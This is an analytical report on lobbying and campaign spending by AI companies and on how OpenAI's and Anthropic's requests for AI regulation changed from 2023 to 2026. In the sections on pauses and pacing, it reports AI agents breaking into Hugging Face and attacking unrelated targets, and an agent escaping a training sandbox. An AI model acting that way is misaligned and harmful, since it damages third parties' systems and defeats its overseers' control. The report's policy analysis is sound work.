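The half-year totals that newspapers reported in July, $2.22 million for OpenAI and $3.53 million for Anthropic, are therefore correct. Anthropic spent more in those six months than in all of 2025. Google and Microsoft spent about $6.5 million and $5 million over the same half-year, roughly the same pace as in earlier years, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Spending has grown steeply only at OpenAI and Anthropic, which started from almost nothing, and Meta still spends about three times as much as Anthropic.

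Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other Big Tech firm, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Estimates of the combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia that quarter conflict. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), put it at about $7.5 million, up 23% from the second quarter and 61% from a year earlier. 24 Orë's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026) put it at nearly $6 million.

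POGO's count is probably higher because it includes the fees of outside lobbying firms, which OpenAI and Anthropic both hire. Legis1, a site that summarises filings, lists $600,000 to DLA Piper and $590,000 to Akin Gump for work on OpenAI's behalf. The firms report these fees as income, but their clients must also include them in their own expenses, so adding the two sets of reports counts the same money twice. POGO's percentages imply a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, roughly $1.7 million more than the $4.42 million in the companies' own reports. The third-quarter gap is similar, at a little over $1.5 million, as one would expect if POGO had added the outside firms' fees each time.

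The same problem probably explains why the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* put Anthropic's lobbying spending at $1.1 million for the last quarter of 2025, while the company reported $840,000. The growth rate is more reliable than the level if both figures being compared use the same method. By either count, the three companies' combined spending set a record in the third quarter.

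Amended filings can also lead to double counting. Anthropic first reported $910,000 for the second quarter of 2025 and then corrected it to $920,000, and both versions remain on file.

Totals for all AI lobbying are much larger, because many organisations other than AI developers lobby on the subject. Lobbyists in Washington earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists now work on AI issues. These figures are a poor measure of lobbying by frontier developers, since they can also include groups such as a hospital chain that wants clearer rules on diagnostic software.

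### Export controls, but no treaties

Companies lobbying for international limits on AI might mention a treaty, an international body or an international standard in their filings. They might also mention the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, which could one day check American companies' compliance with an agreement. Only export controls appear regularly in the three reports examined above. The table counts each distinct entry once.

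| Report | Entries | Export controls | Standards of any kind | Treaty or international body | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October–December 2025 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, January–March 2026 | 16 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, April–June 2026 | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Three reports from two companies are a small sample. The one entry on standards, "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", doesn't indicate whether the standards are American or international. The entries on domestic matters include children's online safety, energy, military procurement, and the effects of AI on jobs.

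The US government imposes export controls alone, and they restrict what American firms may sell abroad, chiefly chips, so they are not international limits in the sense used here. A frontier developer that lobbies for them is asking for a burden on chip makers and foreign rivals while accepting little or none itself. Companies can also keep listing a rule in their filings after the government has decided to drop it. Legis1 reported that Anthropic was lobbying on the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era limit on chip exports, in the third quarter of 2025. The company still listed the rule in June 2026, although the Commerce Department had announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it.

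Filers do mention international matters when they lobby on them. Oracle's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June has a trade page with entries on digital trade and on intellectual property in trade agreements, and it lists contacts with the State Department. Meta lobbied on cross-border data flows in early 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). One organisation that sought federal money for CAISI in 2026 named the centre in its report. So the form alone does not explain why such matters are missing from Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports.

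One innocent explanation is that Congress had no AI treaty before it, and lobbyists mostly work on bills, budgets and agency decisions that are already moving. A company could also raise the subject under a vague heading such as "oversight", or discuss it with foreign governments, whose officials the Act doesn't cover. Still, the State Department would lead most treaty talks, and neither company listed it. So far, these reports show little lobbying in support of the companies' public calls for international rules.

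Even a relevant topic in a lobbying filing can be hard to interpret, as antitrust law shows. According to Gold's headline, AI laboratories lobbied on antitrust in the third quarter of 2026. Companies that agreed to slow down could be breaking antitrust law, so a developer interested in pacing (deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up) would have good reason to seek an exemption. It would have equally good reason to raise antitrust if it wanted to buy a competitor or complain about one.

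### Super PACs

Campaign spending is easier to interpret than lobbying. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. When it pays for an advertisement urging voters to elect or defeat someone, it must tell the FEC which candidate the advertisement concerns and whether it supports or opposes them. Lobbying reports have no entry for support or opposition. Super PACs must name their donors, but a donor can stay hidden by giving through a non-profit group that doesn't have to name its own.

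The largest AI super PAC effort is Leading the Future. Its main funders include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future and a newer group, Innovation Council Action, both want a single national framework that would override state AI laws, and both want to defeat lawmakers who press for tougher rules. The industry argues that 50 sets of state rules would slow development and help China. Meta has set up its own super PACs, mainly for state elections.

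On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group led by two former members of Congress, one from each party. The group favours stronger AI safeguards and opposes overriding state laws without a strong federal standard. Stan notes that Anthropic restricted its contribution to policy education. The restriction probably matters less than it appears to, because the group can then spend more of its other money on elections.

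Anthropic also registered a conventional political action committee, AnthroPAC, in April. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that employees fund it voluntarily, up to the legal limit of $5,000 each per year, and that it gives to candidates of both parties. Donations to both parties look more like an attempt to stay on good terms with Congress than a statement about regulation.

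*The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), published by Campaign Legal Center five weeks before the midterms, gives the best-known estimate of the total. The centre, which advocates stricter campaign finance law, found that AI developers, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and to non-profits that don't disclose their donors. That is nearly five times what POGO calculates OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have spent on federal lobbying since the start of 2024. Issue One had already reported more than $190 million in April, but for large technology companies in general.

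The $180 million is a poor measure of opposition to regulation because it combines money from both sides, and from both companies and individuals. Anthropic's $20 million alone would be a ninth of the total. The centre names OpenAI among the donors, but Brockman donated personally, and he could hold views that his company doesn't. A forecaster who wants to know a company's position should record his donations separately.

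The dates are more informative than the amounts. Leading the Future launched in August 2025, the month after the Senate voted to strip a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI, and its donors were responding to that vote. Their money was good evidence that they expected more state laws, which did follow, but that was already clear from the vote. None of these groups has made an international agreement its cause.

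### What a rise in spending reveals

Forecasters can't treat every rise in AI companies' political spending as a rise in resistance to regulation, partly because some companies support regulation. Anthropic does, and it outspent OpenAI in both quarters of the first half of 2026. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but POGO's article adds that companies differ and that some favour more oversight.

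Anthropic's biggest recent increase in lobbying spending, 86% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, came during its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. The increase had little to do with limits on AI development. Axios found that the topics the company had raised with lawmakers included the main subjects of that dispute, such as procurement and "acceptable use policy". After the June directive on Mythos and Fable, Gregory Allen, a former adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the *Financial Times* that even written policies now come as letters to one company instead of rules for all. When the government makes policy this way, a company may need more lobbyists to protect its own products.

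OpenAI spent a record $1.2 million in the second quarter of 2026. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of corporate influence, reports that the company backed an executive order issued that quarter, on 2 June, and worked on it with the White House. The order set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government a model for up to 30 days of cybersecurity evaluation before release.

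Meta's lobbying spending fell by 17% between the first and third quarters of 2026, but Mark Zuckerberg did not become more supportive of government review of models before release. Much of Meta's lobbying concerns its social networks, on issues such as privacy, encryption and children's safety, and a change in any of these debates can raise or lower the total.

Suppose that eight in ten companies that want to kill a bill raise their lobbying spending, and so do eight in ten that want to rewrite it. A rise in spending would then be no evidence for one aim over the other. The true proportions are unknown, but nothing in the record suggests that they differ much.

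Lobbying spending also doesn't work as a costly signal, because an insincere company could afford it just as easily. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, according to the Campaign Legal Center, and Anthropic's lobbying for half a year cost about 1/280,000 of that. Anthropic's $20 million gift to a group that irritates the administration is better evidence of what it wants, because the gift was larger and riskier, especially while Anthropic is in a legal fight with the Pentagon.

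Whether this money changes what governments do is disputed. Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the *Financial Times* that weak federal rules are a direct result of the lobbying. But President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic together spent less than $1 million that quarter, so the millions they spent later can't explain a preference the administration already had. Meta, Google and Microsoft were spending far more by then, so Kak may be right about the industry as a whole. She also acknowledges that the industry lost its main fight in Congress, over blocking state laws.

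Filings are more useful for judging which proposals companies take seriously. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress. Anthropic named three numbered bills in its first-quarter report and twelve in its second. A company has little reason to pay lobbyists for work on a bill it thinks will die, so those twelve probably had better prospects than the average AI bill, whichever side Anthropic was on. A new agency listed on line 17 can also show where a decision is moving, as the Treasury's appearance did. But by the time these entries become public, the bills have been introduced and officials have often made their intentions known.

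## OpenAI's positions, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's testimony, essays and submissions to governments are more specific than its lobbying reports. The company used them to ask for licensing in 2023, a voluntary scheme in 2025 and mandatory national rules in 2026.

### 2023: licences, inspectors and the EU AI Act

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a federal agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to revoke the licence of a developer that failed to meet safety standards.

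Six days later Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, proposed an international version of the idea in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for AI systems far more capable than people. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear sites and reports breaches to the UN Security Council, which decides what to do about them. OpenAI's proposed agency would have had more power of its own. Above some threshold of capability or computing power, it could inspect systems, demand audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how widely they deployed a model. The three also suggested capping how much frontier capability could grow each year.

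In 2023, OpenAI expected international oversight of AI to come in stages. Companies would adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, individual countries would then write them into law, and an international authority would come "eventually". OpenAI gave no date for the authority and did not specify the threshold above which its rules would apply. It wanted no licences or audits below that threshold, where it placed the products of 2023 because it judged their risks similar to those of other internet technologies.

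OpenAI had meanwhile been trying to narrow the EU's AI Act while it was under negotiation. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes the effort using documents that the European Commission released to TIME. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials and expressed concern that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as "high risk", a label that brings duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. In September 2022, the company sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was not high-risk in itself. OpenAI asked them to drop an amendment covering systems whose text or images people could mistake for human work. It also wanted exemptions for some uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions.

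The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and put lighter duties on "foundation models", a category OpenAI supported. In May, the month he testified to the Senate, Altman had also told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He soon withdrew the remark.

Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, complained to Perrigo that OpenAI asked politicians for regulation but refused when they offered to make its own safety practices the legal minimum. OpenAI replied that officials had requested the paper and that it supported the Act's goals. Its positions were more consistent than Leufer allowed, since it wanted strict rules for future systems and light ones for the systems it was selling. But a company that only wanted to look responsible would have asked for the same thing, because the strict rules would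 have placed no burden on it in 2023. The lobbying also achieved less than it first seemed to, since the final Act does put duties on general-purpose models.

### 2024 and 2025: a federal rule, then a voluntary one

In August 2024 California's legislature was close to passing SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, to oppose it. Kwon argued that the federal government should handle the national security questions raised by frontier AI, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener answered that the bill would apply to any company doing business in the state, wherever it was based. Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, objected that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but now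 opposed an actual bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

Kwon's letter was consistent with Altman's 2023 testimony, which had asked for a federal agency, not a state one. OpenAI contradicted that testimony in March 2025, in its response to the new administration's request for suggestions for an AI plan. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, proposed that companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Officials would gain access and information. Participating companies would get a single point of contact, classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts, and preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same matter.

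Lehane counted 781 AI-related bills proposed in the states that year and cited SB 1047, which had died the previous September, as an example of the kind of law to override. He acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could preempt state law. In an interview, he suggested that the US AI Safety Institute, which the administration later renamed CAISI, could be the main point of contact (Insurance Journal, 2025). A developer that left the scheme would have faced no enforcement. States were the only American governments seriously considering binding rules at the time, so the proposal would have reduced the number of binding limits in the US.

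The company justified this by citing competition with China. Lehane argued that state laws give China an advantage because they are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. For the same reason, he wanted to sort countries into three tiers, with China and its allies in the bottom tier and cut off from American AI.

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be for the US to follow Europe in adopting "heavy-handed" prior approval of AI. Altman said it would be "disastrous". He also said it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of state rules. In 2023 he had wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licences, which are a form of prior approval. The two positions are compatible only if he was objecting to heavy-handed approval rather than to prior approval in general. Cruz's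 loaded question makes that reading possible, but Altman did not renew his call for licensing, even in a lighter form.

### 2026: states first, then Congress

By spring 2026 the industry was failing to get the federal law it wanted. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* described Lehane's response as a backup plan, which he calls "reverse federalism". Large states would pass closely matching laws, companies would treat the result as a national standard, and Congress would eventually adopt it.

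In a policy agenda published on 3 June, OpenAI (2026) backed two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It also backed an Illinois bill, SB 315, which went further by requiring outside audits of developers. Nathan Calvin, a frequent critic of the company, told Politico that this endorsement pleasantly surprised him. Gizmodo, however, presented the state campaign as an attempt to "work the refs" by making each state's rules as favourable as possible. The company's hiring shows that it takes the states seriously. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reports that in September it added policy staff for the Southeast and for state cyber defence, some of them from Amazon and Meta.

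These state laws are binding, and attorneys general can seek fines under California's and New York's. They mostly require developers to disclose, report and submit to checks, and none limits how capable a model may be. Lehane (2026) also warned states against taking on national security decisions or highly technical reviews, which he wanted to leave to the federal government, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*.

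OpenAI's federal proposals had changed too. In the June agenda, the company asked Congress to require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models. It still wanted federal law to preempt state laws, but only those on the same risks and only once a comprehensive federal framework was in place. The same day, OpenAI published a longer version, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). Officials had already opened the debate. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that annotated the blueprint, noted that it came out the day after a White House order on AI and alongside a bipartisan draft bill from two House members.

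As Pielemeier and colleagues observed, OpenAI did not address whether CAISI should be able to halt a release, which is a large omission. Altman may be more willing to support such a power than the agenda suggests. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, compared Altman's plan with those of Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis and found that all three wanted a body able to restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. Only Amodei clearly wanted a federal agency that could block a release outright.

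On 9 September OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory rules before adjourning. Shah (2026), in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, linked the request to the company's own AI agents going rogue. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, argued that AI-accelerated research "demands more than voluntary commitments". He wanted the rules to cover only the few laboratories developing the most capable models, and to exempt small developers and most open models. Among other things, developers would have to notify any organisation whose security their models had broken through. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to notify Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, when OpenAI's models broke into it in July. In 2023 OpenAI had placed its own products below the threshold for strict rules, but by 2026 it was asking for rules that would apply to them.

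The same day, the company endorsed four California bills on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, children's chatbots and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to back some of them, and attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities. The legislature had already passed all four, so the endorsements could influence only the governor's decision to sign, and support that late looks like strategic accommodation.

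The request to Congress is harder to explain that way, because a federal law was not close to passing. The White House preferred voluntary commitments, and Trump was dismissing warnings about AI as "hoaxes". OpenAI therefore had little reason to accommodate a law it didn't expect. But if the company was confident that Congress would not act, it could ask for strict rules without risk. Meanwhile, a super PAC that Brockman helps fund was opposing lawmakers who wanted tougher rules. OpenAI's actions when a specific federal bill nears a vote will be better evidence of its sincerity than its requests in September.

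### From inspectors to shared standards

OpenAI also returned to international rules in 2026, but proposed a weaker body than it had in 2023. In May it supported a US-led global organisation that would include China (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog*, 2026). Fourteen months earlier it had wanted to cut China off from American AI. On 17 June Altman proposed a standards forum to heads of government at the G7 summit in France, and Lehane told reporters afterwards that the countries had begun to agree (Semafor, *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*, 2026).

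Altman described the forum in the *Financial Times* two weeks later. Government representatives and independent experts would set standards and assess risks, and countries and companies that followed the rules would get access to the technology, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The threat of losing access would give the forum some power to enforce its rules, though less over China, which has its own models, than over countries that depend on American ones.

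On 15 September OpenAI also said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body for the industry, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Hassabis, who had proposed in July that an organisation funded mostly by the industry should test the most powerful systems before release. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine or expel brokers because federal law requires those who deal with the public to join and a government agency supervises it. Unless Congress passes a similar law for AI, a developer could leave the standards body.

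Two days earlier, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He wrote that he objected to who would write the rules, not to having rules. Cohere competes with the three companies that would found the body, so he has an interest, but the risk of regulatory capture is real. Lehane had tried to answer that objection in advance by proposing that industry standards complement federal law rather than replace it.

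On 21 September, OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which called for common ways to measure capability and report incidents. OpenAI wanted the US to lead the work, and wanted the standards to include some for recursive self-improvement (The News International, *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts*, 2026). CAISI would work with other countries to write them. The proposal came during US-Chinese talks on AI and just before Altman addressed the UN Security Council (Curi, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, 2026). A Gizmodo article carried in ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) doubted whether Beijing would trust Washington to define global standards.

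The standards would not bind anyone by themselves, and OpenAI named no body that could inspect a laboratory. OpenAI had asked Congress for a mandatory law twelve days earlier, so delaying national rules is a possible motive for the call but not the most likely one.

### Pausing its own training

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused some of its training for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. It put a major training run on hold and introduced closer monitoring. Staff must now pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a security alert is false. The company estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing used by the work it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

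In its November statement, OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox (a sealed-off test environment). The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". It was probably OpenAI's second pause, since news of an earlier one had come out in August.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping and the industry had settled on the milder word "pacing". Fortune (2026) noted that both companies were reportedly preparing to go public and seemed to be competing to look more careful than each other.

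A pause is a better signal than an essay because it requires a greater sacrifice. But a company whose models have just broken into another firm would need to stop and repair its security whether or not it wanted binding limits. No outsider decided how long the August pause should last or what it should cover. Two weeks is also short enough that an insincere company might pause for the sake of its reputation, particularly just before selling shares.

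### Limits on superintelligence

*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 23 November 2026) reported a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever, that developers agree on limits and measure progress towards them with a shared score called perplexity. Altman and Brockman adopted the idea a week later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

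Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If *p*₁, *p*₂ … *p*ₙ are the probabilities a model gave to the words that actually came next, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it had chosen each time among four equally likely words. Better models score lower, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. The score takes little compute to calculate, but it depends on the test text, and a model trained on that text will score too well. Developers would need a trusted party to keep the test secret. The score also doesn't measure what a model can do with tools or in large teams of copies.

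Altman and Brockman proposed limits that could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, provided that a developer shows its safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. They argued that laboratories must share the same rules or the cautious ones will fall behind. But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) found that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. They said only that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

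*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) called the statement a "fancy" way of saying that there are no limits. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) mocked Altman for worrying about a pace that he helps to set. Both criticisms have merit, since OpenAI could sign the statement today and change nothing about its next model. Still, the company objected in 2025 to rules that might slow American developers at all, and it now accepts in principle that developers should wait before reaching some levels of capability.

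### What changed and what did not

| Date | What OpenAI asked for | Of whom | Would it bind? | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | General-purpose models kept out of the "high risk" class | EU officials | It would narrow a binding law | EU and national regulators |
| 16 May 2023 | Licences for the most powerful systems | US Senate | Yes | A federal agency |
| 22 May 2023 | Inspections, audits and limits on deployment | Governments in general | Yes, eventually | An international authority |
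| March 2025 | Voluntary partnership, with preemption | White House | Only the states | Nobody |
| June–September 2026 | Required evaluations, audits and incident reports | Congress | Yes | Federal government, with CAISI as tester |
| 15 September 2026 | Joint standards body | Other developers | Not without a law | The body itself |
| 21 September 2026 | Global technical standards | US and other governments | No | Nobody named |
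| 30 November 2026 | Limits on superintelligence | Other developers | Unclear | Nobody named |

OpenAI's position on prior approval changed in 2025 and has only partly changed back. Altman asked for licences in 2023 but rejected prior approval in 2025. In 2026 the company wanted compulsory testing but did not say whether a model that failed could still be sold. Its terms for preemption also changed. In 2025 it proposed exempting developers from state laws if they joined a voluntary scheme, but in 2026 it proposed exempting them only under a binding federal scheme. Lehane's July and September essays did not mention preemption, but this was only a change of emphasis, because he still wanted one national standard and the June agenda still asked for preemption.

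OpenAI has consistently held that strict rules should cover only the most capable systems, and it has preferred federal rules to state ones since at least 2024. It is less clear whether its position on international rules has changed. In 2023 it expected voluntary steps and national laws to come before an international authority, so its 2026 proposals could be the early stages of the same plan. But it has stopped asking for inspectors, and a forum that writes standards would not need them.

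OpenAI usually attributes its changes in position to changes in the technology. That explanation fits 2026, when its models had become much more capable and had broken into other companies' systems, but not 2025, when the company asked for less regulation even though models were more capable than in 2023. The better explanation for the 2025 change is that an administration that disliked AI rules had taken office since 2023.

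## Anthropic's positions, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's requests to governments, like OpenAI's, softened after 2023 and hardened in 2026, but Anthropic never proposed a purely voluntary scheme in between. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out most of its positions in testimony, letters and essays.

### 2023 to 2025: from safety tests to disclosure

On 25 July 2023, ten weeks after Sam Altman called for AI licensing before a Senate subcommittee, Amodei told the same subcommittee that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out large biological attacks. He wanted new models to pass demanding safety tests, including some run by outsiders and government security experts, before release. He also asked Congress to secure the AI supply chain, from chip-making equipment to stored models, and to fund better ways of measuring risk, because the science of testing was still young.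 Requiring models to pass tests before release is a form of prior approval, so Anthropic's proposal was similar to the licensing OpenAI wanted.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, included some of these ideas. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The state attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules.

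In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, if legislators amended it. It wanted the state to hold developers responsible for catastrophes instead of enforcing detailed precautions in advance, and it objected to a proposed state agency for frontier models. In August legislators dropped the agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

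Two years later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained his "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 by pointing to Anthropic's own safety policy. He wrote that when the company gave itself a fixed list of requirements, those that hardly mattered could take up 95% of the work, while the list missed some of the biggest risks. A law is much harder to rewrite than a company policy.

The amendments to SB 1047 are good evidence that Anthropic could shape a bill, since they matched requests it had made in writing about three weeks earlier. Its support for the finished bill was a poor guide to whether it would become law. The legislature passed the bill within days of Amodei's letter, but Newsom vetoed it a month later.

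After an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Anthropic argued that governments should enforce transparency about companies' safety plans. A month later OpenAI asked the White House for a voluntary partnership. The two companies also differed over federal preemption of state AI laws. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Amodei opposed the moratorium in the *New York Times* on 5 June, calling it too blunt and proposing a federal disclosure standard instead. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Although his article came 26 days before the vote, it gave forecasters little new information because 40 state attorneys general had publicly objected in May.

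On 8 September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the California bill that replaced SB 1047. The new bill requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The bill has no audits, no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing a dangerous model. The legislature passed it within a week of the endorsement, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. Anthropic had been asking for enforceable disclosure since February, before anyone could have known whether the bill would pass, which suggests that the late endorsement was not just strategic accommodation.

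### The essays of January and June 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei (2026) warned at length of AI's dangers but asked governments to intervene as little as the risks allowed. Lawfare reads him as limiting government action to market failures, for example where each laboratory would like to be careful but would lose out by being careful alone. Amodei thought it unrealistic to stop the technology or even slow it substantially.

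By June he thought disclosure rules were not enough. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding security flaws, had convinced him that AI was now a matter of national security. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. Outsiders would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block any model that failed.

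Amodei wanted the law to guard against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and Anthropic soon had its own reason to want that protection. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how government action took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days in June. These were Mythos and Fable, the models in the directive on foreign use. A statute would limit the government to published grounds for blocking a release, so Anthropic could want one for commercial as well as safety reasons.

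### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Eight months earlier, he had thought a substantial slowdown unrealistic. He argued for slowing down first because AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, as it was helping to build its successors. His second reason was that in July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of more capable but equally badly behaved agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

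Before Amodei proposed pacing, an open letter had asked governments to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers, in one country or worldwide, build systems beyond a set level of capability. Amodei's version would require outsiders to confirm that companies had taken enough time to make their models safe, but it would not halt training. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for safety researchers to learn much from them. In 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

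He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

**Embedded evaluators.** Each developer would give a team of outside assessors the same kind of access its employees have. The assessors would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Amodei put this step first because without it nobody could verify a promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to it without waiting for other companies.

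**Coordination among democracies.** Frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult, presumably because of antitrust law, and would need government support.

**Global coordination.** The US and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's, to the extent that they could verify compliance. Meanwhile, they would keep their chip export controls.

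Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the general direction, according to VandeHei and Allen. Competitors who reach the same view in a day are more likely to be reacting to the same events than to one another's arguments. The summer's incidents, which officials had also seen, explain this agreement better than Amodei's essay does.

### Part 2: five principles for a law

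On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law and listed what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). The table lists each principle alongside Anthropic's practice.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does without it |
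|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by agencies or licensed outsiders, with power to block release or internal training | Decides for itself whether a model is ready |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access at every frontier developer | Has let in three organisations |
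| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help improve its successors | Waits 14 days |
| Pacing | No training or deployment past set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety | Has delayed its next model by at least six weeks |

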